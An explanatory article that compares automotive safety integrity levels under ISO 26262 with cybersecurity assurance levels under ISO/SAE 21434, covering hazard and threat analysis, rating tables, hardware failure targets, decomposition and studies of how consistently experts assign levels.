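# Cybersecurity assurance levels and automotive safety integrity levels compared

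## What are safety and cybersecurity levels, and why does a car have both?

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) are grades that car makers attach to requirements on a vehicle's electronics to show how much care each requirement calls for. ASILs come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and run from A, the least stringent, to D. A hazard too mild to need an ASIL is rated QM, for "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality processes suffice. CALs come from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association SAE International. The standard describes four levels, from CAL 1 to CAL 4.

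The two scales look alike, and engineers have asked whether a team that has worked out one level could infer the other from it. The question also has some relevance to AI developers, who now sort their models into capability tiers by the harm the models' abilities could enable and have to decide how much evidence of safety each tier should require.

### Malfunction and attack

In an imaginary car with electronic braking, sensors at the pedal and wheels send readings to a brake controller, a small computer that works out how much pressure each wheel needs. A hydraulic unit then applies that pressure. Both standards call these parts together an item, meaning the equipment that delivers one function of the whole vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), gives braking as an example. The controller also exchanges messages with the rest of the car over an internal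 network. A gateway, which filters traffic between parts of that network, links it to a cellular unit with a permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer uses this link to read fault codes and send new software to the brake controller.

On a motorway, a car could brake hard for no reason, or barely brake when the driver presses the pedal. Either could happen because something broke or because somebody caused it deliberately.

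Functional safety deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, limits the standard to malfunctions of electrical or electronic systems. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn contact or a flipped memory cell, from systematic failures, such as a programming error in the pressure calculation of every car in the series. Fire and electric shock fall outside the standard unless such a malfunction directly causes them.

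Cybersecurity deals with attack, which ISO/SAE 21434 defines as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". In the imaginary car, an attacker might exploit a software flaw to take control of the cellular unit remotely, get past the gateway, and then send forged braking commands or replace the brake controller's software. The brake controller may be working as designed when it obeys the forged commands.

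The difference in cause changes the arithmetic. Suppose that the car has two braking channels and that each fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 over some period (the figures are only illustrative). If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same period with a probability of 1 in 100 million. ISO calls failures dependent when this multiplication does not hold, that is, when

$$P_{AB} \neq P_A \times P_B,$$

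and safety engineers go looking for shared causes, such as a common power supply, that would spoil it. An attacker is a shared cause with a purpose. Someone who finds a flaw in software that both channels run can disable them together, at a moment of his choosing, and no table of failure rates predicts when. ISO/SAE therefore expresses risk through the impact of an attack and its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out.

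Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate in advance, but a car's security can drop overnight, with no change in the car, when somebody publishes a new attack technique. ISO/SAE 21434 warns that known attacks may have changed by the time a company reuses an old component, and it requires companies to manage vulnerabilities until they end cybersecurity support for the product.

The harms considered also differ. ISO 26262 deals with injury to people, so it does not cover a thief copying the driver's location history from the cellular unit. A cybersecurity analysis rates financial, operational and privacy harm as well as harm to safety.

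So the manufacturer analyses the brakes twice. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts from malfunctions and produces safety goals, such as preventing the car from braking hard unless the driver or a driver-assistance function asks for it. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts from attackers and produces cybersecurity goals, such as preventing anyone from altering braking commands through the cellular connection. An ASIL applies to a safety goal, and a CAL applies to a cybersecurity goal.

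ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines, including functional safety, and lists conflicting requirements as one topic to discuss. For example, requirements could conflict in the brake controller. Checking a cryptographic code on every braking message guards against forgeries but adds delay, and the safety engineers want the brakes to respond within milliseconds.

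### What a level grades

The A in CAL stands for assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary part of the 15026 series of standards, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", though people often use the word loosely to mean protection. The claim must specify a property, the limits on it, and the time and conditions for which it holds. For the brake controller, the claim might be that pressure never rises without a valid request, over fifteen years and at any temperature the car will meet. Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all be evidence for it.

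Suppose one team tests the controller for a week, another spends six months testing it with outside reviewers, and neither finds a fault. Both teams may give the same best estimate of its quality, but the six-month team has much better grounds for its estimate. ISO/IEC/IEEE makes the general point that effort to reduce the uncertainty around an estimate can be worthwhile even if the estimate doesn't change. People need stronger grounds the more they depend on a system.

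With that definition in hand, it is possible to pull apart three quantities that the word "level" tends to run together.

| What the level grades | The question, for the brake controller | An example of such a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How much harm could wrong braking do, and how readily could it come about? | The risk value in ISO/SAE 21434, from 1 to 5 |
| Required strength of protection | How hard must an attack be, or how rare a failure, once the protection is in place? | Targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility that should remain after controls |
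| Required rigour of work | How broad, deep, formal and independent must the engineering be? | The CAL |

Krzeszewski (2024) is co-convener of the working group behind ISO/SAE 21434. According to his *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, the threat analysis yields the risk value, the TAF sets how strong the countermeasures must be, and the CAL sets how rigorous the process must be.

A security measure can have a strong design but poor assurance, or the reverse. A team could protect the cellular link with an excellent cipher but program it carelessly and without review. Another team could test a four-digit access code exhaustively and prove that it works perfectly. An attacker would get through either, by exploiting a programming error in the first or guessing the code in the second. More testing would not fix the second design, because the code would still have only four digits.

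ISO/IEC/IEEE also separates risk from confidence. It defines a level of risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, and an integrity level as a degree of confidence that a system meets a particular claim, which represents a requirement on a risk-reduction measure. The standard does not define "integrity" by itself because, according to a note, the relevant communities have never agreed on what the word means in this phrase.

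The ASIL is harder to place in the table because it covers both strength and rigour. ISO defines it as one of four levels that specify which requirements and safety measures an item needs to avoid unreasonable risk. Engineers derive the ASIL from an estimate of risk, but it is not itself a measure of risk. Its requirements include methods of design and review, which concern rigour, and, at the higher levels, targets for hardware failures, which concern strength. Cybersecurity splits strength and rigour between the TAF and the CAL, which causes a good deal of the difficulty in translating between the scales.

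An "ASIL D microcontroller" is one whose maker claims it can meet ASIL D safety requirements. The term does not mean that the part is dangerous or that a car containing it is safe.

### Why grade the work at all

Applying the most demanding methods to every component of a car would be impractical, and a reading lamp does not need the scrutiny that the brakes need. Levels let a manufacturer focus its reviewers and test benches where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, ISO/SAE 21434 lets a team omit most of the product development requirements for threats with the lowest risk value, although the team still has to treat any remaining risk.

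The other reason is that the manufacturer is responsible for the car but builds little of it. It buys the brake controller from a supplier, who buys the microcontroller inside it from a chip maker. Each buyer has to tell the seller how much safety and security is enough. Both standards provide for a written agreement that divides the work between customer and supplier, and a level lets them state much of it briefly. Krzeszewski lists this among the motives for both cybersecurity scales. The CAL was meant to match process rigour to criticality along the supply chain and make communication efficient, and the TAF was meant to specify how strong a supplier's countermeasures had to be.

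A shared scale matters most when a supplier designs a part before it has a buyer. A chip maker may design a microcontroller years before any car maker orders it, which ISO/SAE calls out-of-context development. The chip maker has to assume a use and derive requirements from it. Whoever later builds the chip into a brake controller must check whether those assumptions hold there, and make changes if they do not. The level on the data sheet is only a starting point, because it leaves out which hazards or attackers the chip maker had in mind.

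### Where the standards came from and where they stand

Both scales descend from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electronic safety functions across industry, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for dangerous failures. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail dangerously between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level divides the permitted rate by ten, so SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. The standard also sets requirements for the development process, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a design mistake.

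ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508 to cars. The first edition, in 2011, covered series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. It replaced the safety integrity level (SIL) with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which engineers set from the severity of the possible injury, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. The second edition, in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO also lists references to cybersecurity among that edition's main changes.

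A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in August 2021 and replaced SAE J3061, a document from 2016. Over 100 experts from 14 nations developed the new standard, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *SAE and ISO Publish Joint Automotive Cybersecurity Standard*. Its definition of an item is modified from the one in ISO 26262. Its only normative reference, meaning a document whose content partly counts as requirements, is Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the hazard analysis. The CAL was less finished than the rest of the standard. According to Krzeszewski, work on the concept began in 2017 and a first version went into an annex, while the group dropped the TAF because it ran short of time.

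Both standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is legally binding in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. It requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Before an authority approves a new type of vehicle, the manufacturer must also show that it has assessed the risks to that type and taken proportionate measures against them.

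Revisions of both standards are under way or planned. For ISO 26262, work on a new Part 3 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The page also shows the part's title changing from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Public comment on new drafts of Parts 7, 8 and 9 is scheduled to start on 14 October 2026, according to *AUE/32/1*, BSI's page for the British committee that follows this work. The comments must then be resolved and the drafts approved. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said not to expect the third edition until sometime in 2027, which now looks like the earliest possible year.

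The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further off. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, reported that the working group had settled the scope in November 2025 and expected to start drafting in 2026 and to need three years or more, which suggests publication in 2029 at the earliest. The scope will not change, so other standards will still cover systems outside the vehicle, such as the server in the example that sends software to the brake controller. The group plans to draw on its newer work on CALs and TAFs, which has gone into a separate specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected that specification in the first quarter of 2026, but BSI still lists it at the approval stage.

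## How does ISO 26262 set an ASIL, and what does each level demand?

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes early, usually before anyone has designed the circuits or written the software. The team rates the item as if it had no safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be.

### From malfunction to safety goal

The team begins by listing what the item does and how each function could go wrong. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, published a worked example for a lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The analysts applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions, to cover the ways it could fail: the function is lost, done too much, done too little, done intermittently, done in the wrong direction, done without a request, or stuck. They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard.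 Many malfunctions have the same effect on the road, so the final list had only five hazards, such as excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane. For the imaginary brake controller, "without a request" yields the hazard of unintended braking.

Next the team considers the situations in which the hazard could occur, since unintended braking is far more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. A hazard combined with an operating situation is a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of lights going out on a winding country road in the dark. NHTSA's analysts built 48 situations by varying the car's speed, the type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present. For each situation, they worked out a likely crash, such as a head-on collision, and rated it.

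The team rates severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), and a table converts the three ratings into an ASIL. The team then writes a safety goal for the hazard, which takes the highest ASIL the hazard reached in any situation. For unintended braking, the goal might be "The brake controller shall not build up pressure without a valid request." Hazards rated QM need no safety goal.

A safety goal usually has other attributes besides its ASIL. *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) describes two of them. The safe state is the state the item enters to avoid the hazard, and the fault tolerance time is how long an actuator can stay in an unsafe state before the situation becomes hazardous. For undue braking, the paper mentions 100 milliseconds in certain situations. The brake controller would have to detect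 its error and release the pressure within that time.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Severity describes the harm to anyone involved, including people outside the car. It has four classes:

- **S0**: no injuries.
- **S1**: light and moderate injuries.
- **S2**: severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable.
- **S3**: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries.

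Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 0 for no injury to 6 for an untreatable or fatal one. An example in the standard uses the AIS to define the severity classes more exactly. A crash belongs in S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury exceeds 10%. It belongs in S2 if the chance of grade 3 or worse exceeds 10%, and in S1 if only the chance of grade 1 or worse exceeds 10%.

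Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not the probability of the malfunction itself, which nobody knows at this stage. The team can rate exposure by duration or by frequency. The frequencies below are from the 2011 edition, as given in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

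| Class | Description | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | – | – |
| E1 | Very low probability | No figure | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Low probability | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | Medium probability | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High probability | Over 10% | Almost every drive |

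Duration is the better measure of exposure for a malfunction that causes immediate harm, such as unintended braking, and frequency is better for a fault that stays hidden until a situation reveals it. For example, a broken anti-lock function may go unnoticed for weeks until the driver brakes on ice, so how often the driver brakes on ice matters more than how long they spend on it.

Controllability is the chance that the people involved can avoid the harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that the term refers to control by the driver and not by the car's electronics. Other people count too, for instance a pedestrian who can step out of the way. The classes are:

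- **C0**: controllable in general.
- **C1**: simply controllable. At least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm.
- **C2**: normally controllable. At least 90% can.
- **C3**: difficult to control or uncontrollable. Fewer than 90% can.

### The ASIL table

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
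| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The ASIL can be found without the table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. This doesn't work if any rating is zero, because a hazardous event rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL.

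Suppose the imaginary car brakes with full force on a motorway without a request. A lorry behind could hit it at high speed and kill people, so severity is S3. Drivers spend well over 10% of their time at such speeds on such roads, according to NHTSA's ratings, so exposure is E4. The driver cannot release brakes he never applied, and the lorry driver may have no time to react, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the safety goal gets ASIL D.

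If the fault could occur only while the car was towing a trailer, and towing took up less than 1% of operating time, the exposure would fall to E2. The crash would be as bad and as hard to avoid, so the sum would be 8 and the event would get ASIL B.

Only one of the 36 combinations gives ASIL D, and half give QM. Loss of braking on all wheels typically reaches D, and loss of braking on the rear wheels alone reaches C. Headlights and brake lights are typically B, and tail lights are A.

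NHTSA warns that a low ASIL does not necessarily mean mild consequences. A hazard with the highest severity can be rated ASIL A or QM if people rarely encounter the dangerous situation or can easily control it.

### A rough frequency budget

The addition works because the classes behave roughly like powers of ten. Let $\lambda$ be the number of malfunctions per hour, $p_E$ the share of time that the car spends in the dangerous situation, and $p_C$ the share of people who would fail to avoid the harm. Let $T_S$ be the highest rate of harm that society tolerates for an injury of severity $S$. Then the design is acceptable if

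$$\lambda \times p_E \times p_C \leq T_S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \leq \frac{T_S}{p_E \times p_C}.$$

At the upper end of each class, $p_E$ is 1 for E4, 0.1 for E3 and 0.01 for E2, and $p_C$ is 1 for C3, 0.1 for C2 and 0.01 for C1. Each class down therefore raises the tolerable malfunction rate about tenfold and lowers the ASIL by one step, so adding class numbers amounts to adding logarithms. In the towing example, exposure falls by two classes, so the brakes could malfunction about a hundred times as often for the same number of deaths.

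Severity fits the same scheme only by convention. One class of severity counts for as much as one class of exposure, roughly a factor of ten, so a possibly fatal injury weighs about as much in the table as ten severe injuries that people would probably survive. This ratio is a value judgement, and other societies or industries might choose a different one.

The hourly failure-rate target makes sense only for random hardware failures. Systematic failures have no hourly rate, so for these a higher ASIL can only require more careful work. An attacker can choose when to act, which also undermines the reductions in ASIL for low exposure and high controllability.

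### Methods of work

An ASIL determines which methods the standard recommends for design, review and testing. The table below shows the 2011 edition's recommendations for testing software units (the smallest pieces that engineers test separately), as Khastgir and colleagues reproduce them. One plus sign means "recommended" and two mean "highly recommended".

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
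| Check the unit against its requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Check its interfaces with other units | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Inject faults, for example by corrupting a stored value | + | + | + | ++ |
| Measure its use of memory and processor time | + | + | + | ++ |
| Run the design model and the finished code on the same inputs and compare the results | + | + | ++ | ++ |

No test in this list is exclusive to ASIL D. The level determines how hard it is to leave a test out, since a team that skips a highly recommended method has to justify what it did instead. Comparing the model with the code adds considerable cost, according to Khastgir and colleagues, and this gives companies a reason to prefer a B rating to a C.

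Other tables in the standard also recommend stricter methods at higher ASILs. At ASIL A, engineers can describe a software design in ordinary language and check it in a walk-through with colleagues. At C and D, the standard highly recommends semi-formal notations, such as state diagrams with defined rules, and more formal inspections. It also calls for reviewers with greater independence at the higher levels.

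### Hardware targets

The standard also sets numerical targets for hardware. *Three Considerations for Automotive Powertrain Safety and Security* (Rajaram and Belz, 2021) lists them by level. The last column is in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
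| ASIL A | None | None | None |
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | At most 10 FIT |

A single-point fault breaks the safety goal by itself. If a shorted transistor opens a brake valve and nothing in the car intervenes, the short is a single-point fault. The metric measures how much of the hardware's total failure rate is free of this problem:

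$$\text{single-point fault metric} = 1 - \frac{\text{rate of faults that break the safety goal by themselves}}{\text{rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware}}$$

A latent fault does no harm by itself, but it disables a protection without anybody noticing. A failed monitoring circuit, for example, matters only once the thing it monitors fails too. The latent fault metric is the share of faults, excluding single-point ones, that are not latent.

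If the safety-related parts in the brake controller have a combined failure rate of 500 FIT, ASIL D permits at most 5 FIT of single-point faults and, among the other 495 FIT, at most about 50 FIT of latent faults. Single-point faults at that maximum use half of the overall limit of 10 FIT, leaving 5 FIT for combinations of faults. If a more complicated controller fails at 2,000 FIT, a single-point fault metric of exactly 99% would allow 20 FIT, twice the overall limit, so the designers would need at least 99.5%. The percentages therefore measure how well the protection covers the hardware, while the overall limit caps the failure rate that remains, however many parts the controller has.

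Even ASIL D permits some dangerous failures. If a million cars each run for 8,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 8 billion hours, over which 10 FIT would permit 80 dangerous failures and 100 FIT would permit 800.

The targets also show how rough the frequency budget is. ASILs B and C share a limit of 100 FIT, although the table of ratings suggests a tenfold difference. ASIL A has no limit, and the figures for ASIL B are only recommendations.

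### Inheritance and decomposition

A safety goal applies to the whole item, so engineers break it down into requirements for the controller, its sensors and its valves, and then for individual circuits and software units. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal above it. In the lane-centring example, NHTSA derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from five safety goals.

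If a part serves several requirements, the highest ASIL applies to all of it. Suppose the microcontroller in a brake unit controls pressure (ASIL D) and stores fault codes for the garage (QM). The manufacturer must develop the fault-code software to ASIL D as well, unless it can show that this software cannot disturb the pressure-control software, for example by overwriting its memory or taking up processor time.

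Inheritance would make large parts of a car expensive, so Part 9 of the standard permits decomposition. A team may split a requirement into two redundant requirements with lower levels, provided that either one alone would satisfy the original and that the parts that fulfil them are sufficiently independent. The permitted splits are:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
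| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. This again resembles adding logarithms, because the failure probabilities of independent protections multiply.

In the brake controller, one processor could calculate the pressure while a separate one checks the pedal and cuts power to the valves if nobody has asked for braking. The team could then develop each processor's software to ASIL B. Engineers write this level as B(D) to show that it came from an ASIL D requirement and that the team must still integrate and test the two together to ASIL D. The hardware targets don't change, because they apply to the safety goal as a whole.

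The second protection adds little if one cause can disable both processors, so the standard requires an analysis of dependent failures before a team can claim the lower levels.

### Where judgement enters

Because an ASIL's requirements depend on three ratings, it matters whether different teams would choose the same ones. In NHTSA's lane-centring analysis, changing one assumption about the driver moved four of the five hazards from ASIL B to ASIL D. The system both steers and controls speed, and the driver is supposed to watch the road. The analysts rated an unexpected loss of lane centring as B if they assumed the driver was watching, but as D if they assumed the driver had stopped paying attention, as some drivers of such cars do.

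Ellims and Monkhouse (2012), in *Agonising Over ASILs*, describe similar difficulties from their work on in-wheel electric motors. For severity, they found that the standard offered examples but no process. Almost any loss of control at speed is S3 if a team rates the worst possible outcome, but a team that rates the average accident might never reach S3. In British data, injuries of grades 5 and 6 together accounted for less than 10% of all accidents.

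Exposure has the opposite weakness, because a team can divide driving situations as finely as it likes. If half of all driving takes place on motorways, motorway driving is rated E4. Splitting it into ten equal slices by weather and traffic leaves each slice with 5% of driving, or E3, so an ASIL D hazard becomes ASIL C in every slice. Taking the worst case across the slices still gives ASIL C, although the driver is in as much danger as before. Ellims and Monkhouse call this "salami slicing". They also say that in accident data, typical severity may rise as the analyst selects a narrower and rarer kind of accident.

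Controllability can be the hardest of the three to rate, because people react unpredictably in emergencies. Ellims and Monkhouse cite brake reaction times from 0.32 to more than 4 seconds. They also note that the standard does not include the concept of partial control, in which a driver brakes too late to avoid a crash but early enough to make it milder.

### What happened when experts rated the same hazards

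Khastgir and colleagues studied the problem with twelve people from North America and Europe who had experience of automotive safety assessment, most of them from suppliers. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the ISO 26262 committee's discussions. Three groups of four each rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. In the first event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the second it braked without cause.

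The groups rated both events in four 25-minute rounds. After the first and third rounds, the researchers shuffled the members but kept the same moderator at each table. Before the third round, they handed out rules for converting measurable quantities, such as speed and time to collision, into ratings for severity and controllability.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
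|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | No full agreement | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM (no ASIL), which would let a team skip every special requirement of the standard.

The rules did not produce agreement at first, partly because the groups had to guess some of the inputs. Under the severity rules, a pod travelling faster than 16 kilometres per hour scores S2 if it hits a pedestrian who is moving at less than 2 kilometres per hour, and S3 if the pedestrian is walking faster. The event description did not make clear how fast the pedestrian was walking. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4, yet for the collision it varied more than severity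 or controllability did.

In the last round, all three groups gave unintended braking an ASIL of A, but they disagreed on the ratings behind it. Two groups rated the severity S1 and the third S2. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings must add up to 7 for ASIL A, so the third group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did. Khastgir and colleagues also say that a closer look at the components gives a different picture.

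The experiment was small, with twelve people, two events and no statistical test. Every group rated the events without the rules first, so practice and discussion might explain any improvement as well as the rules do. Controllability is also awkward to rate for a pod with no driver. The results are good evidence that experienced people can disagree widely when they have little time and information, but much weaker evidence of how much two well-prepared teams would disagree about an ordinary braking system.

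Beckers and colleagues gave a structured method to eight master's students in Munich, who had worked in the car industry for one to four years alongside their studies. The students analysed an electronic steering lock, first alone and then in groups. Most had never done a risk assessment under ISO 26262, but the researchers reported high precision, meaning that a large share of the students' entries were correct, and a significant improvement after group discussion. The study shows that beginners can follow a clear method and benefit from discussion, but not that experts would agree on a new product for which there are no known correct answers.

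### Replies to the problem

One response is to write better rules for classifying hazards. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results, but only for collisions involving motion control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. Khastgir and colleagues judged the 2015 version inadequate because it had a table for severity but no guidance for exposure or controllability. They planned to recalibrate their own rules and add some for exposure. Two of their three groups thought rules made the process more objective, while the third objected that the rules were themselves open to interpretation.

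People who follow the same rules can also agree on a wrong answer. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to question the rules' validity and left validation to future work. Some rules look odd. When braking is moderate and a pod is less than 6 metres from an obstacle and less than a second from impact, it scores C2 if it is moving below 11 km/h but C1 if it is moving at 11 to 16 km/h. It is not obvious why the faster pod should be easier to control.

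Others want to change the procedure. In *SAHARA*, Kemmann (2015) proposes a structured, model-based analysis to make the results depend less on the experts' experience. A second team could also repeat the analysis independently, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical given the industry's deadlines and costs. Expert review is a common way to assess controllability, but Galaske, Farid and Bengler observe in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability of Advanced Driver Assistance* that the industry's code of practice gives no quantifiable requirements for it.

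Where drivers' reactions can be measured, the results are a firmer basis for a rating than an opinion about drivers in general. A fault in one in-wheel motor pulls the car to the side, so Ellims and Monkhouse injected torque faults into a test car and recorded the reactions in 89 runs. Reaction times were under half a second, consistent with a reflex, and similar for small and large faults. This matched earlier research on steering faults and gusts of wind. Ellims and Monkhouse then set the limit for unintended turning at the point where the car reaches the edge of its lane. On the test car, a fault of 600 newton metres reached the limit that the earlier research had found tolerable. Designers can use such a figure to keep faults small enough for drivers to correct.

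Ellims and Monkhouse nevertheless think that engineers worry too much about ASILs. The work an ASIL requires makes errors more likely to be found, but only if the team knows what counts as an error. For example, a safety goal that relies on the driver to shift into neutral during an emergency is wrong, because few people would think of it in time. Developing the car to ASIL D would give the manufacturer very good evidence that the car meets this goal, but the goal would still be wrong.

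## How does ISO/SAE 21434 rate a threat and set a CAL?

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) gives each threat a risk value and supplies the facts a team can use to set a CAL. Because the risk value and the CAL depend on different facts, a threat can have a low risk value and the highest CAL.

A team can carry out a TARA at any point in a vehicle's life, from early design to the discovery of a flaw years after the sale. ISO/SAE 21434 sets the steps and the rating scales but lets each company choose its own rating rules. The example rules in its annexes are informative, meaning a company may use others.

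### From asset to attack path

The team first lists the assets, which are the parts or data worth protecting. For each asset, it names the property that an attack could damage: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody can change it without permission) or availability (it is there when the car needs it). In the imaginary car, one asset is the braking message sent to the brake controller, and its most important property is integrity.

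A damage scenario describes what happens to road users if the property fails. An example from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) that fits the imaginary car is unintended full braking at high speed, which leads to a collision with another vehicle. The threat scenario is the cause of the damage, in this case somebody forging braking messages. An attack path is a series of steps that carries out the threat, such as the remote route through the cellular unit and the gateway to the brake controller.

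One threat scenario can have several attack paths. For example, an attacker could forge the commands by plugging a device into the diagnostic connector under the dashboard instead of using the cellular link.

The standard's worked example is a headlamp system. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) reproduce two of its threats in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

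| Step | Lamp goes out | High beam stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Message that switches the lamp on or off | Message about approaching cars |
| Property | Integrity | Availability |
| Damage scenario | The car hits a tree at night at medium speed | The lamp stays on low beam at night |
| Threat scenario | Forged "off" message | Flood of messages |
| Start of the attack path | Bluetooth connection of the navigation unit | Bluetooth dongle in the diagnostic connector |
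| Impact | Severe (safety) | Moderate (operational) |
| Attack feasibility | Medium | Low |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 |

### Rating the impact

The team separately rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy harm in each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating must follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, so a crash in class S3 counts as severe.

Financial, operational and privacy harm have no equivalent of the medical injury scale, so companies have to set the boundaries between ratings themselves. EVITA, an earlier research project on the security of in-car networks, used losses of about €10 for low, €100 for moderate and €1,000 for heavy. It also rated harm to several vehicles one grade above the same harm to one. The severity classes of ISO 26262 make no such distinction, although an attacker who can forge braking commands in one car over the cellular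 link may be able to do it in every car of that model. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company can add its own impact categories if it justifies them.

The impact rating has to come from the damage, not the attack technique. Marques and colleagues tried to rate the headlamp threats with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns that lists a typical severity for each. They gave the forged "off" message a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They attribute the difference to feasibility, but it seems to come from impact. The catalogue lists the typical severity of the Bluetooth attack as "high", and their matrix would have returned 4 for "very high". The catalogue's figure describes a typical system, so it cannot account for a car losing its headlamps at night. Their feasibility score is also flawed because it adds points for the skill an attack requires, which makes harder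 attacks look more feasible.

### The attack-potential scale

The team next rates the feasibility of each attack path, from very low to high. Annex G of the standard gives three example methods. The most detailed one, based on attack potential, comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In this method, the team gives points for five kinds of effort. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the values in Annex G.

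| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0; up to a week: 1; up to a month: 4; up to six months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several kinds of bespoke: 9 |

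Elapsed time includes the time to find the weakness and exploit it. Restricted knowledge is information that companies share only with one another, such as a supplier's specification. The window of opportunity covers what access the attacker needs and for how long. Specialised equipment is something an attacker could get without much trouble, while bespoke equipment has to be made for the purpose.

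The points add up to the attack potential, and more points mean a harder attack:

$$\text{attack potential} = \text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{window} + \text{equipment}$$

| Sum | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

If the steps of an attack path need different levels of a factor, a team can rate the path at the highest one. In *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), Dantas, Nigam and Ruess rate a path as needing an expert when one step needs an expert and another needs only a proficient attacker. This works less well for elapsed time, because the durations of successive steps add up.

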